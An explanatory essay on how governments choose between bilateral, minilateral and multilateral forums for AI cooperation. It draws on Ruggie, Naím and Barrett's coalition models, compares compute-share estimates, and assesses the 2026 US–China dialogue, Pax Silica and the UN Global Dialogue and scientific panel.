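# Choosing between bilateral, minilateral and multilateral routes for international AI cooperation, and how the choice affects escalation

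## The three kinds of forum and what is being chosen

Governments use agreements, talks and joint bodies to try to manage artificial intelligence (AI), a technology that crosses their borders. The subjects range from children's online safety to autonomous weapons and accidents with frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. A government that wants to cooperate on any of these must choose a forum, which determines who takes part and how they reach decisions. Bilateral forums join two governments. Minilateral forums join a small group of states that the founders choose for their capability, interests or shared outlook. Multilateral forums are open to all states, or to all that meet general conditions, and apply common rules to every member.

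Governments used all three kinds of forum in 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes about six weeks in which the G7, a club of seven rich democracies, met at Évian and all 193 members of the United Nations (UN) met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. In September the United States and China agreed to set up their own AI dialogue. Where states negotiate affects how fast they agree, whom the result binds, whether the promises last and how threatened the states outside feel.

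### Why a headcount does not settle it

In 1990 Robert Keohane, an American scholar of international institutions, defined multilateralism as the coordination of national policies by three or more states. In his 1992 article *Multilateralism*, John Ruggie considered this too loose because it includes arrangements that work on the opposite principle. His main example is the trade system that Hjalmar Schacht devised for Nazi Germany from 1934. Germany negotiated with each partner separately over the goods, quantities and prices. It often bought more than it sold, then made its partners spend the balance on investments in Germany or on overpriced German goods, which made them doubly dependent on Germany. Such a system could have included every country in the world and still consisted of separate deals between Germany and each partner.

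Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the postwar trade treaty, pairs of countries also bargained over tariffs, but the most-favoured-nation rule required any member that cut a tariff for another to extend the cut to all members. For Ruggie, this rule is what made the treaty multilateral. He defines multilateralism as coordination among three or more states through "generalized" principles of conduct, which govern a class of actions regardless of who the parties are or what would suit them at the time. He draws the same contrast in security. In an alliance, state A promises to defend B against C, while in a collective security system A also promises to defend C against B, and so cannot choose in advance which of them to side with.

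If one government agrees with another to exchange warnings about accidents with certain AI models, then makes ten more such deals, it has eleven bilateral agreements, each on its own terms. A single rule requiring any state that hosts a frontier model to warn every other party of a serious accident would be multilateral in Ruggie's sense, even with only five parties.

The two forms also rest on different expectations about fairness. Bilateral partners want each exchange to balance, while members of a multilateral arrangement accept a rough balance over time and across all their dealings, which Keohane called diffuse reciprocity. Ruggie concedes that this makes multilateralism demanding and probably rarer. It would demand a lot of a leading AI state, which would have to share information now with states that may have nothing comparable to offer for years.

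Ruggie's test concerns the rules inside a forum and leaves open who may join. He points out that NATO applied general principles among a limited membership. Miles Kahler's *Multilateralism with small and large numbers*, from the same year, adds that postwar multilateralism also tended towards universal membership, with fairly low barriers to entry, although states always had to meet some conditions to join.

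*New Multilateralism* (2021) also traces the word "minilateralism" to Kahler, and credits its popularity to the journalist Moisés Naím. In *Minilateralism*, published in the magazine Foreign Policy in 2009, Naím argued that very large negotiations had stopped producing results. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases had 184 ratifications, but the United States, then the second-largest polluter, had not ratified it. He proposed inviting "the smallest possible number of countries needed to have the largest possible impact" on a given problem. He put this "magic number" at about 20 for trade and for climate, because the G20 countries accounted for 85 percent of the world economy and the 20 largest polluters for 75 percent of emissions. He put it at 21 for nuclear proliferation. Naím expected the states left out to call this undemocratic, and answered that the small group should admit any country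 willing to accept its rules.

Naím's magic number is less exact than it looks, because it depends on what is counted. He counts shares of output for trade and shares of emissions for climate, but for HIV/AIDS he counts shares of deaths, which measure who suffers from a problem rather than who can solve it. The same difficulty arises with AI. Tanner and colleagues report a UN scientific panel's finding that the United States has roughly 75 percent and China 15 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers. By that measure the magic number is two, and a minilateral deal would simply be a bilateral one. The number is larger if it includes the states that make the chips, or those that a cyberattack could hurt. Naím's pessimism about large forums is also dated, since nearly every state adopted the Paris climate agreement in 2015.

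*Debating "Minilateralism"* (2009), a lawyer's post on the international-law blog Opinio Juris, appeared within days of the essay and objected that the argument over big and small groups all but ignored norms and legality. The objection still applies to AI. Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on technology supply chains, has 24 signatories, and 29 countries have signed the agreement to found the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. These totals are close, but they don't show on what terms a newcomer could join or whether the same rules would apply to everyone.

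### Four features of a venue

A government settles four things when it picks a venue: membership, the decision rule, legal force and publicity. The decision rule is how participants turn discussion into an outcome. Legal force matters because a binding agreement creates obligations under international law, while a political declaration does not, though a state that breaks a declaration may damage its reputation. Publicity is how much of the agreement outsiders can read. These are separate choices, so a small forum does not have to produce a quiet, informal deal, or a large one a binding agreement.

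Two agreements can each have two parties and still differ widely in their other features. The defence treaty between the United States and Japan, which Ruggie discusses as a typical bilateral arrangement, binds both parties and has a published text. In November 2026 the American and Chinese presidents, meeting in Shenzhen, reached an understanding about military AI. The public learned of it from a television interview with the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. In one sentence Bessent said that it required humans in "any military decisions" and that it ruled out autonomy for "major military actions", which leaves unclear whether it covers all military decisions or only major actions. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither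 government has explained how the understanding will work.

Large forums do not necessarily make law either. The Global Dialogue in Geneva had the widest possible membership but produced no binding commitments. A mid-sized group can go further. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states, has produced a convention on AI, which Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) single out in *Network architecture for global AI policy* as binding, unlike the many voluntary codes.

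Decision rules vary just as freely. Under a consensus rule, any participant can block an outcome by objecting. Either side can always do this when only two governments are involved, so the rule becomes a real choice only with a third member. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review of proposals for new bodies, treats the choice between consensus and majority voting as an open question, along with the choice between a formal organisation and an informal club. Practice can also differ from the formal rule. The UN General Assembly may decide by vote, but in December 2025 it adopted by consensus its twenty-year review of the World Summit on the Information Society, a UN process on digital development.

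Publicity is also a matter of degree. In September 2026 Beijing and Washington each issued their own summary of the plan for an AI dialogue. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, uses the term "AI Dialogue", while the White House version refers to a "Super Intelligence" dialogue.

These were the main venues for international AI cooperation at the end of 2026. The signatory counts for Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organization date from June and July. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) describes that organization's founding agreement as a treaty.

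| Venue | Members | Decision rule | Legal force | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China AI dialogue | 2 | Both must agree | Non-binding | Risks and benefits of AI; incident warnings |
| G7 | 7 states, with the EU | Consensus | Political declarations | Child safety, supply chains, incident sharing |
| Pax Silica | 24 signatories | Each state chooses whether to sign | Non-binding declaration | Supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths |
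| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 signatories | As its founding agreement provides | Treaty | Cooperation on AI innovation |
| Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) | 21 economies | Consensus | Non-binding | Digital and AI policy |
| OECD | Mostly high-income states | Consensus | Non-binding AI principles | Policy for trustworthy AI |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | States that join, European or not | Each state ratifies for itself | Binding | Human rights, democracy, rule of law |
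| Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons | States party to the convention | Consensus | Protocols bind states that accept them | Autonomous weapons |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | 193 states | Discussion only | Non-binding | Opportunities, access, safety, human rights |
| UN scientific panel on AI | 40 experts | The experts agree a report | Advisory | Evidence on AI and its effects |
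| AI for Good summit (International Telecommunication Union) | Governments, companies, civil society | Discussion only | Non-binding | Testing, agent security, infrastructure |

None of these venues puts the United States and China under binding rules on frontier models. The table also shows that states rarely have to choose only one forum. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that a Chinese spokesperson, asked whether the dialogue with Washington would be enough for global AI governance, said that the UN should remain the main channel and that the dialogue should also continue.

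Scholars call such a collection of overlapping bodies, none of them in charge of the others, a regime complex. *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a Carnegie Endowment working paper, expects AI governance to take this form and sees advantages in it, since governments can match the membership to the issue and can start with declarations where a treaty would take too long. Kerry and colleagues favour the arrangement more strongly, arguing that having several centres of effort gives protection when one fails. The Carnegie paper is more explicit about the drawback that dissatisfied states can go forum shopping, taking an issue to whichever body suits them or founding a rival one. It expects this above all between adversaries such as the United States and China.

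### Escalation, and where AI comes into it

Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict between states, from economic retaliation to the use of force. De-escalation is any step that lowers that intensity or makes a further rise less likely. States can escalate without wanting a fight. In a security dilemma, one state acts to protect itself, another feels less safe and responds in kind, and the first takes that response as confirmation of its original fear.

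AI contributes to escalation partly because states fear each other's AI capability. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. AsiaOne reported that Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using online. A measure Washington considers defensive can look to Beijing like an attempt to keep China weak. It also gives China another reason to build its own chips, which Bessent said it was already doing.

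Military AI can also shorten the time available for decisions. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, lists intelligence analysis, targeting recommendations and command and control among its uses. Each of these can speed up a step between a first warning and a response. A government that expects its rival to move faster has less time to find out whether an alarm is false, and more reason to act before it knows. Two states can then escalate towards war by accident or misreading. China warned of "strategic miscalculation" in a 2021 position paper that Lonergan quotes. This argument is based more on how such systems work than on any record of past crises, but it applies even if humans still make the launch decision.

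Confidence-building measures are the usual first remedy. Lonergan describes them as voluntary, non-binding steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and help them communicate. Examples include hotlines, advance notice of exercises, and incident channels, which are agreed lines for governments to warn each other of serious AI incidents. The new US–China dialogue is to include an incident channel and an exchange of testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Lonergan distinguishes these measures from arms control, since the planned ones do not limit what either side builds and do not include verification, a means of checking that parties keep an agreement. They therefore address the problem of decision time better than the fear of capability, because a phone call can correct a false alarm but cannot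 reassure a government whose rival really is ahead.

It is harder to establish whether the format itself can calm a security dilemma. Ruggie thought in 1992 that it could. He pointed to Europe, where common institutions had changed relations between old enemies such as France and Germany. The Asia-Pacific had no such institutions, he argued, and the United States and Japan hardly dared question their bilateral treaty for fear of setting off arms races. The comparison gives his view some support, but the two regions differed in many other ways, and states that already trust each other find it easier to build common institutions.

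### The questions in order

For an official choosing a venue, the decision turns on seven questions, and the early answers narrow the later ones.

1. Which states does the agreement need? If a state that could defeat its purpose stays out, the other merits of the venue hardly matter.
2. Who else should have a seat? States with little AI capability may still suffer the harm, or have to apply the rules at home.
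3. How long will talks take, and who can block them?
4. What will make the promises hold? The answer may be verification, legal force or simply the wish to go on dealing with the same partners, and group size affects each of them differently.
5. How will the states outside react? Much depends on accession terms, the published conditions on which they may join later.
6. What direct contact do rivals need, even if they also sit together in a larger forum?
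7. When should the parties move to another venue? That depends partly on each state's outside option, meaning what it can do or obtain if the present talks fail.

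## Working out which states an agreement needs

An official choosing members for an agreement should start with the danger and identify the states that can cause or stop it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could cause a catastrophe, applies this to shared standards and incident reports, which help only if they cover the actors and activities relevant to the hazard. Sometimes one capable state is enough, but in other cases the absence of a single state can defeat the whole agreement.

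### How separate efforts combine

The economist Jack Hirshleifer explained the difference in 1983. A public good is something, like clean air, that benefits people whether or not they paid for it, and economists had usually assumed that its supply was the sum of everyone's contributions. Hirshleifer described an island where each family builds the sea wall along its own stretch of coast. The island is only as well protected as its lowest stretch of wall, so this is a "weakest link" problem. When several anti-missile batteries defend a city against one missile, a single hit is enough to save it, so this is a "best shot" problem.

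Scott Barrett, an economist who studies treaties, later applied these types to states. A review of his book *Why Cooperate?* gives asteroid diversion as an example of the best-shot type. One rich state might gain enough to pay for the system alone but would still prefer another state to pay. Reducing greenhouse gases depends on total effort. Eradicating smallpox was a weakest-link problem because the virus could have spread again from any country that still had it. The last natural case was in Somalia in 1977.

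Publishing a safety method is close to a best-shot problem. If one laboratory finds a reliable test for deception in AI models and publishes it, every developer can use it. Rivals can also share some of this work with little harm to their own interests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda by scientists from several regions, compares this to Boeing and Airbus exchanging safety information, and lists risk evaluations and certain verification mechanisms as candidates for sharing. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) warned that safety research may lack funds because it is a public good, and proposed a joint international project to pay for it. Only the discovery is a best-shot problem, though, because a published test gives no protection against a developer that declines to run it.

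Slowing a race towards more powerful AI depends mainly on the total effort across developers, with large developers counting for more than small ones. This is harder than cutting pollution, because a state that holds back may lose its lead to one that does not. An agreement therefore needs the states with most of the capability and any state close enough to overtake them while they hold back.

Preventing the release of a dangerous model is a weakest-link problem, because one release can undo the caution of every other developer. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, the numbers that the model learned in training, so anyone can download, run and alter it. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) concludes that the developer then has almost no ability to limit misuse. An agreement therefore needs every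 state that hosts a developer able to build a dangerous model, but not all 193 UN members. That may mean two states at first and a dozen a few years later.

Hirshleifer found that people are less inclined to leave the work to others in weakest-link problems, since each person's neglect would waste everyone's effort, including their own. This is only slightly reassuring for AI, because a company that publishes a powerful model gains users and influence, whereas a family on the island that builds a low wall only saves labour.

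### Measuring coverage by capability

An agreement's coverage is better measured by its members' share of the dangerous capability than by the number of signatures. Estimating that share involves identifying the capability that creates the danger, finding a measure of it, and adding up the shares held by the states that would join. The total is informative when the problem depends on total effort, but it can badly mislead when the problem depends on the weakest link, since an agreement covering 90 percent of capability fails if one developer in the other 10 percent can build and release a dangerous model.

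Computing power is the usual measure, because training a frontier model takes a lot of it and chips are physical objects that outsiders can try to count. The UN panel's figures, 75 percent for the United States and 15 percent for China, leave 10 percent for everyone else and cover only the 500 largest known clusters. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found the same American and Chinese shares in a dataset of about 500 systems, which may be the source of the panel's figures. The paper estimates that its dataset covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, but considers the national distribution broadly representative. Staff at the US Federal Reserve (2026) treat the Chinese data as a lower bound because so much of China's infrastructure is hidden.

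Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, has more recent estimates. Its *Geopolitics of AI* used customs records and domestic production to estimate in October 2026 that 72 percent of AI computing power since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China made itself. Epoch AI also found that five American companies owned 71 percent of the world total at the end of 2025. *Compute Forecast*, from Europe 2031, a scenario project about Europe's future in AI, uses Epoch AI's ownership data to put China's share at about 11 percent, measured by electric power.

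These estimates put the two leaders in the same order, but the ownership data exclude smuggled chips, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's total. Including them would raise an 11 percent share for China to about 16 percent.

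Rented computing is a larger gap, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not own most of the chips they use, and Chinese companies can rent chips in other countries. Epoch AI left such rentals out of its smuggling estimate and noted that US rules generally allowed them, though Washington has since tightened those rules. National totals also include a lot of computing that has little to do with frontier AI. Epoch AI concludes that most of the world's AI computing probably goes to other uses, such as choosing which advertisements people see.

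Developers in China produced a third of the 107 notable AI models that the UN panel counted for 2025, more than twice China's share of computing power.

| What it measures | United States | China | Elsewhere | Source | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters, 2025 | 75% | 15% | 10% | United Nations | Unknown clusters; who uses the chips |
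| AI computing power since 2022, by final location | 72% | About 10% | About 18% | Epoch AI | Who rents the chips |
| Notable AI models, 2025 | 59 | 35 | 13 | United Nations | How capable each model is |

These measures all miss the states that supply the leaders. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The Netherlands and Taiwan hold little of the world's AI computing power, yet an agreement to limit the supply of chips could hardly work without them. They may also matter for checking compliance. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, expects verification to need international cooperation because the hardware supply chain is global. China has not managed to do without these suppliers.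 Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

Taiwan also shows how the need for a particular participant can rule out a venue. It makes most of the chips, but a UN treaty on chip production would exclude it because it is not a UN member. Beijing also objects to any forum that treats Taiwan as a state. APEC avoids the problem by admitting "economies", and Tanner and colleagues report that Taiwan endorsed the principles of Pax Silica in a separate joint statement.

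### The smallest group that can hold together

Even when every state would gain from an agreement, each may prefer to let others carry the cost. A simple model shows how many will take part. Suppose that ten identical states are considering a costly safety measure. Each state that adopts it pays *c*, and its effort gives every state, including itself, a benefit *b*. Because *b* is smaller than *c*, no state will act alone. If *k* states join, the payoffs are:

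- for each member, *kb − c*
- for each outsider, *kb*

Joint action is worthwhile for the members once *kb* is at least *c*. The smallest such group therefore has *c/b* members, rounded up to a whole number.

Let *b* be 3 and *c* be 10. Three members would each receive 9 and give up 10, a net loss of 1, so they would not go ahead. Four members would each receive 12 and give up 10, a net gain of 2. The six outsiders would also receive 12 each but give up nothing.

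Whether the group lasts depends on two conditions, which economists borrowed from the study of cartels. VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* lists them alongside the requirement that the agreement be profitable:

- **Internal stability:** no member would do better by leaving.
- **External stability:** no outsider would do better by joining.

The group of four meets both conditions. If one member left, the other three would lose by continuing, so they would stop and the leaver would get 0 instead of 2. If an outsider joined, it would get 5 × 3 − 10 = 5 instead of the 12 it now receives without contributing. A group of five is unstable because if one member left, the other four would still gain by continuing, and the leaver's payoff would rise from 5 to 12.

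Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, derived this result from a slightly more general model, in which cooperation can also be worth more to members than to outsiders. Barrett concluded that states achieve the least cooperation where they have the most to gain from it. Changing only the benefit, while keeping ten states and a cost of 10, shows why.

| Benefit *b* from each member's effort | Stable number of members | Net gain per member | Gain per outsider | Total gain achieved | Total gain if all ten joined |
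|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 10 | 1 | No outsiders | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 12 | 80 | 200 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 12 | 100 | 500 |

When each state's contribution is worth little, the agreement works only if every state joins, so each member knows that leaving would end it. If each contribution is worth a lot, two members have reason to continue alone. They cannot credibly threaten to stop if others stay out, so the others stay out. Universal membership can therefore be a sign that an agreement requires little of its members.

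States differ far more than the model allows, and the model assumes that members keep their promises. Later models with more general costs and benefits can produce large groups even where the gains from cooperation are large. Barrett argues that the Montreal Protocol on substances that damage the ozone layer fits the theory despite its near-universal membership. The ban was worth so much to industrial countries that each would have wanted it even if no other country acted, so cooperation itself added little. The treaty also restricted trade with non-members, which discouraged states from staying out.

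The trade restriction changes the calculation for an outsider. In the example, a state that joins gives up 10 and gains 3, a net loss of 7. If membership also brought something worth more than 7 that outsiders could not get, every state would join. Access to advanced chips or early warnings about dangerous models might be worth that much to some states. A published safety method would not work, because outsiders could read it too.

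### Whether the United States and China are enough

By the UN panel's figures, a deal between the United States and China would cover 90 percent of the computing power in the largest known clusters. Companies in the two countries also develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. No limit on frontier training could work without both, and adding a third state would raise the measured coverage by a few points at most. A pair also does better in the model, where Barrett shows that two identical states in this position can always sustain full cooperation, but three sometimes cannot. The United States and China are far from identical, though, and a proportional cut would require the United States to give up about five times as much computing power as China.

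Turbov (2026), in *Beyond the AI arms race*, rejects the view of AI as a race between two players. His project analysed 1,041 policy documents from international bodies, including the UN, NATO, the African Union and ASEAN, and found them converging on similar priorities, such as data protection and accountability for automated decisions. He also argues that threats from people running capable AI on ordinary hardware call for a wider response than any bilateral deal could provide. The documents are good evidence that many states could cooperate on everyday uses of AI, but weak evidence about frontier training, which most of these bodies have no means to restrain.

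His point about ordinary hardware is the more serious one for a two-state agreement, because capability spreads as costs fall. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average gap between the best open-weight and closed models at about three months in October 2025. For January to May 2026, Epoch AI found an average gap of four months, similar to the difference in measured ability between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

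Other estimates are longer. In October 2026 Epoch AI found a lag of six to seven months in cyber skills, and Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that a British government institute found four to seven months. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Models can memorise published answers during training, so the private tests are probably the better guide. All the estimates are within a year, which is short compared with the time governments usually take to negotiate a treaty.

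A model a few months behind the frontier can still do harm. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the updates. Epoch AI put the cost at roughly $1,000 per attack. In 2025, Epoch also found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the frontier's performance within a year.

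At the same time, fewer actors are able to train the next frontier model. Pilz and colleagues found that the hardware cost of the leading AI supercomputer had roughly doubled every year, reaching $7 billion by March 2025. If the trend continues, the leading system in 2030 will cost about $200 billion and draw nine gigawatts, as much power as nine nuclear reactors produce, and few states could host it.

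Which states an agreement needs therefore depends on how it defines its subject. If it covers the largest training runs at any given time, two states may continue to account for most of them for years. If it covers a fixed capability, such as the skill to attack a power grid, a two-state agreement will cover fewer of the relevant models as cheaper ones reach that level. The two states may gain only the months between the first closed model with that capability and an open copy. Those months are still useful if governments spend them repairing vulnerable systems.

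China and the United States could gain more time by controlling releases at home, since the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies. Beijing could ask those companies to withhold the weights of models above an agreed level of risk, and Washington could ask the same of American developers. That would cut off the main source of strong open-weight models for now, but copies already downloaded would remain available, and developers elsewhere would have a reason to release replacements.

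Two governments can agree on a rule, test it and admit other states as they approach the threshold. This makes sense where two states can achieve something alone, such as on incident warnings. But the arithmetic of the stable group is a reason not to assume that others will follow. Once the pair is restraining itself, a third state already benefits from the added safety and may be able to catch up. It will join only if membership brings something it cannot get outside, or if staying out begins to harm its interests. A pair that intends to expand should therefore decide at the start what it can offer new members. It should also define the threshold in terms of capability, so that the rule determines which state needs to join next without a new political argument.

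### Middle powers moving first

Some writers would start with states that have money, markets or industrial skills but no leading AI developer. Emrys Schoemaker, who directs the Global Digital Governance Lab in Geneva, argues that such states need not choose between an American and a Chinese patron, because they could pool computing power, buy AI services together and bargain as a group. In November 2025 Smart Africa, an alliance of African governments, created an Africa AI Council to pool resources in this way. The UN panel also suggests that developing AI may now require coalitions of countries to gather the data, capital, energy and talent.

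Europe has the strongest claim to leverage. It has ASML, a large market whose rules foreign companies must meet, and the capital to build some alternatives of its own. Turbov counts the power to convene as another source of leverage, since a host can shape the agenda. He credits ASEAN with more influence than its technology would suggest because the United States, China and India all have to deal with it in their initiatives. The Netherlands and South Korea used their power to convene when they started the REAIM summits on military AI.

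Each kind of leverage has limits. ASML's machines contain American technology, which gives the US government its own say over where they go, and refusing to sell new machines doesn't affect chips already in use. Market rules work only if governments are willing to enforce them, and the European Union has just delayed the high-risk obligations in its AI Act by 16 months. Joint purchasing needs money, and Schoemaker concedes that the Africa AI Fund, announced at $60 billion, has so far disbursed little of it.

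Above all, the middle powers lack capability of their own. If every state except the United States and China stopped training large models, the restraint would cover 10 percent of the computing power in the UN panel's figures, while restraint by those two countries would cover the other 90 percent. The middle powers' share may grow. The *Compute Forecast* assumes that countries outside the United States, China and Europe will hold about 11 percent of the world's AI computing power by the end of the decade, and counts almost 24 gigawatts of announced projects in the United Arab Emirates, India, South Korea and elsewhere. Many of these projects may never reach full size. American companies also own many of the data centres abroad, so a host government may have little control over how the chips are used. According to the UN panel, most governments, including those of many advanced economies,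 also lack the expertise to assess a frontier model.

The middle powers are also not a ready-made group. Germany, the Netherlands and the European Union all joined Pax Silica in June 2026, which puts Europe's most valuable supplier inside an American-led initiative. The Dutch would have to decide whether using their position on behalf of a middle-power coalition is worth some risk to their relationship with the United States.

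Middle powers can still usefully go first on best-shot problems. A few of them could pay for safety tests in languages that the large developers neglect and publish the results for everyone. The UN panel reports that models produce unsafe answers more readily in these languages than in English. Middle powers could also draft rules for incident reports and test them among themselves. But their own restraint would do little to limit frontier training. Their best opportunity there is to offer Washington and Beijing something both need, such as help tracking chips through the supply chain, in return for a say in the terms of a limit.

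## Deciding whether states with little AI capability need a seat

Only a few of the UN's 193 member states could limit frontier training. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) reports that more than 150 countries have no major computing hub for AI, and that 118 are outside the existing international initiatives on AI governance. The case for giving states with little AI capability a seat depends on whether the seat carries a right to speak, a vote or the power to block an outcome.

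### What wide membership can add

If a rule covers only some countries, developers can train a model, or sell access to one, from a country that has not accepted it. Camelli and de Mooij expect a patchwork of national rules to create loopholes, and each new member closes one. This matters most for downloaded models, which people can run almost anywhere. Evidence of the problem would be developers moving to such countries after a rule takes effect, then moving less often as more countries adopt it.

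Standards for testing or reporting also depend on governments to apply them at home. Officials who helped write a standard understand it and have a stake in it, so they may be quicker to put it into law or government purchasing contracts. A researcher could check this by comparing the share of drafting states that later applied the standard with the share of other states that did. The comparison would have to account for keener states being more likely to take part in the drafting.

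Governments also know things about their own countries that developers do not. A health ministry may be the first to notice that a chatbot gives dangerous advice in a language its developer never tested. Wide membership would prove useful here if a report from such a ministry led a developer to change its tests. States can contribute in this way without a vote, as long as they have a way to send reports and someone is obliged to read them.

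Legitimacy is harder to observe. A rule is legitimate when governments accept that they ought to follow it even if it does not suit them, and a fair procedure is one reason they might. Camelli and de Mooij see legitimacy as the UN's main advantage over the OECD and the G7, which they concede can move faster on technical standards. Natorski (2025) notes in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that only a few states take part continuously in the most important present arrangements, which supports their complaint about those arrangements. High attendance would not prove that a forum had gained legitimacy. Better evidence would be a state complying with a rule it had unsuccessfully opposed, but there are still very few common rules on AI that could provide such a test.

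### The first Global Dialogue

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance gives every member state a seat. The UN General Assembly adopted the Dialogue's founding resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), without a vote in August and limited it to civilian AI and two days a year. Two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, choose the main topics and write a summary. Governments do not negotiate a text at the meeting. The organisers must rely on existing UN resources and voluntary contributions.

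The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance held its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*, from CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy, reports more than 3,000 participants, delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. The Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) reports 2,200 participants from over 100 countries. By either count, more than half of the UN's members attended. The United States took part only at working level. According to Tanner and colleagues, an adviser from the White House science office spoke about adopting AI, economic growth and protecting liberty.

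The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas of "emerging convergence" in the co-chairs' summary:

- AI holds promise for development, provided that governments weigh its opportunities against its risks.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills affect which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI.
- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, matter throughout the life of an AI system.
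- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

Few governments would dispute anything in the summary, and none had to sign it, so it is weak evidence that they would agree to a deal that required concessions.

The consultation before the meeting is more informative. Over six months, the organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions from governments, companies, researchers and civil society. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), a release from the UN agency for digital technologies. Capacity-building means help with things like computing power, skills and public institutions. Most other groups ranked safety first.

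The ranking suggests what many governments would use a seat to ask for. They may still care about safety, since a ministry that cannot test a model may need the skills before it can do anything else. ITU also treats governments as one group, so the ranking may not show differences between rich and poor states. Still, an official who wants limits on dangerous models can expect to bargain, and access to computing power or training may persuade many governments to join.

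The co-chairs of the second session, in New York in May 2027, have a harder task because they must consult governments to agree on "common understandings" about the priorities for AI governance. These will feed into a UN review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that called for the Dialogue. The Dialogue currently has no mandate to meet again after New York, and the General Assembly may use the review to decide whether it continues. More than 500 of the submissions asked for the process to continue after Geneva.

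Tanner and colleagues report a discussion in which some participants saw the first session as the first real opportunity for governments in the Global South to shape AI governance, while others found the talks abstract. At the Global Network Initiative's own meeting in Geneva, participants asked for more openness about how the organisers set the agenda and for more than symbolic inclusion. The 2027 text will be a better test of whether equal seats change what governments will accept. If it only restates the four themes from Geneva, the sceptics will have a strong case.

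### The scientific panel

States that cannot test frontier models need others to tell them what the models can do. The same resolution created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to assess the evidence for them. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General recommended them after an open call that drew more than 2,600 candidates, and the General Assembly appointed them. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, so the United States and China together can hold at most four of the 40 places despite their lead in computing power.

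The United States let the founding resolution pass but opposed the appointments to the UN's AI panel in February 2026. Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026) reports that the vote was 117 to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, while China, Russia and America's European allies voted in favour.

The resolution asks for annual reports that are relevant to policy but "non-prescriptive". The panel's co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, made no policy recommendations in the preliminary report of July 2026. Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded, explains that they wanted to keep the panel's work from becoming politicised. This is sensible because a government that dislikes a recommendation has a motive to attack the science behind it. But a small ministry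 without AI experts must then work out for itself what to do about the findings.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gives governments a much larger role than the UN's AI panel does. They help define its questions and approve its summaries, and each assessment takes six to seven years. Oweke's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* describes a dispute over whether the AI panel should work in a similar way. Developing countries wanted some link between governments and the panel, and more say in nominating experts. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Oweke once represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI, so he knows the dispute from one side. The final design lets the AI panel work faster, but it gives the states that most need the panel's advice less control over it than they sought.

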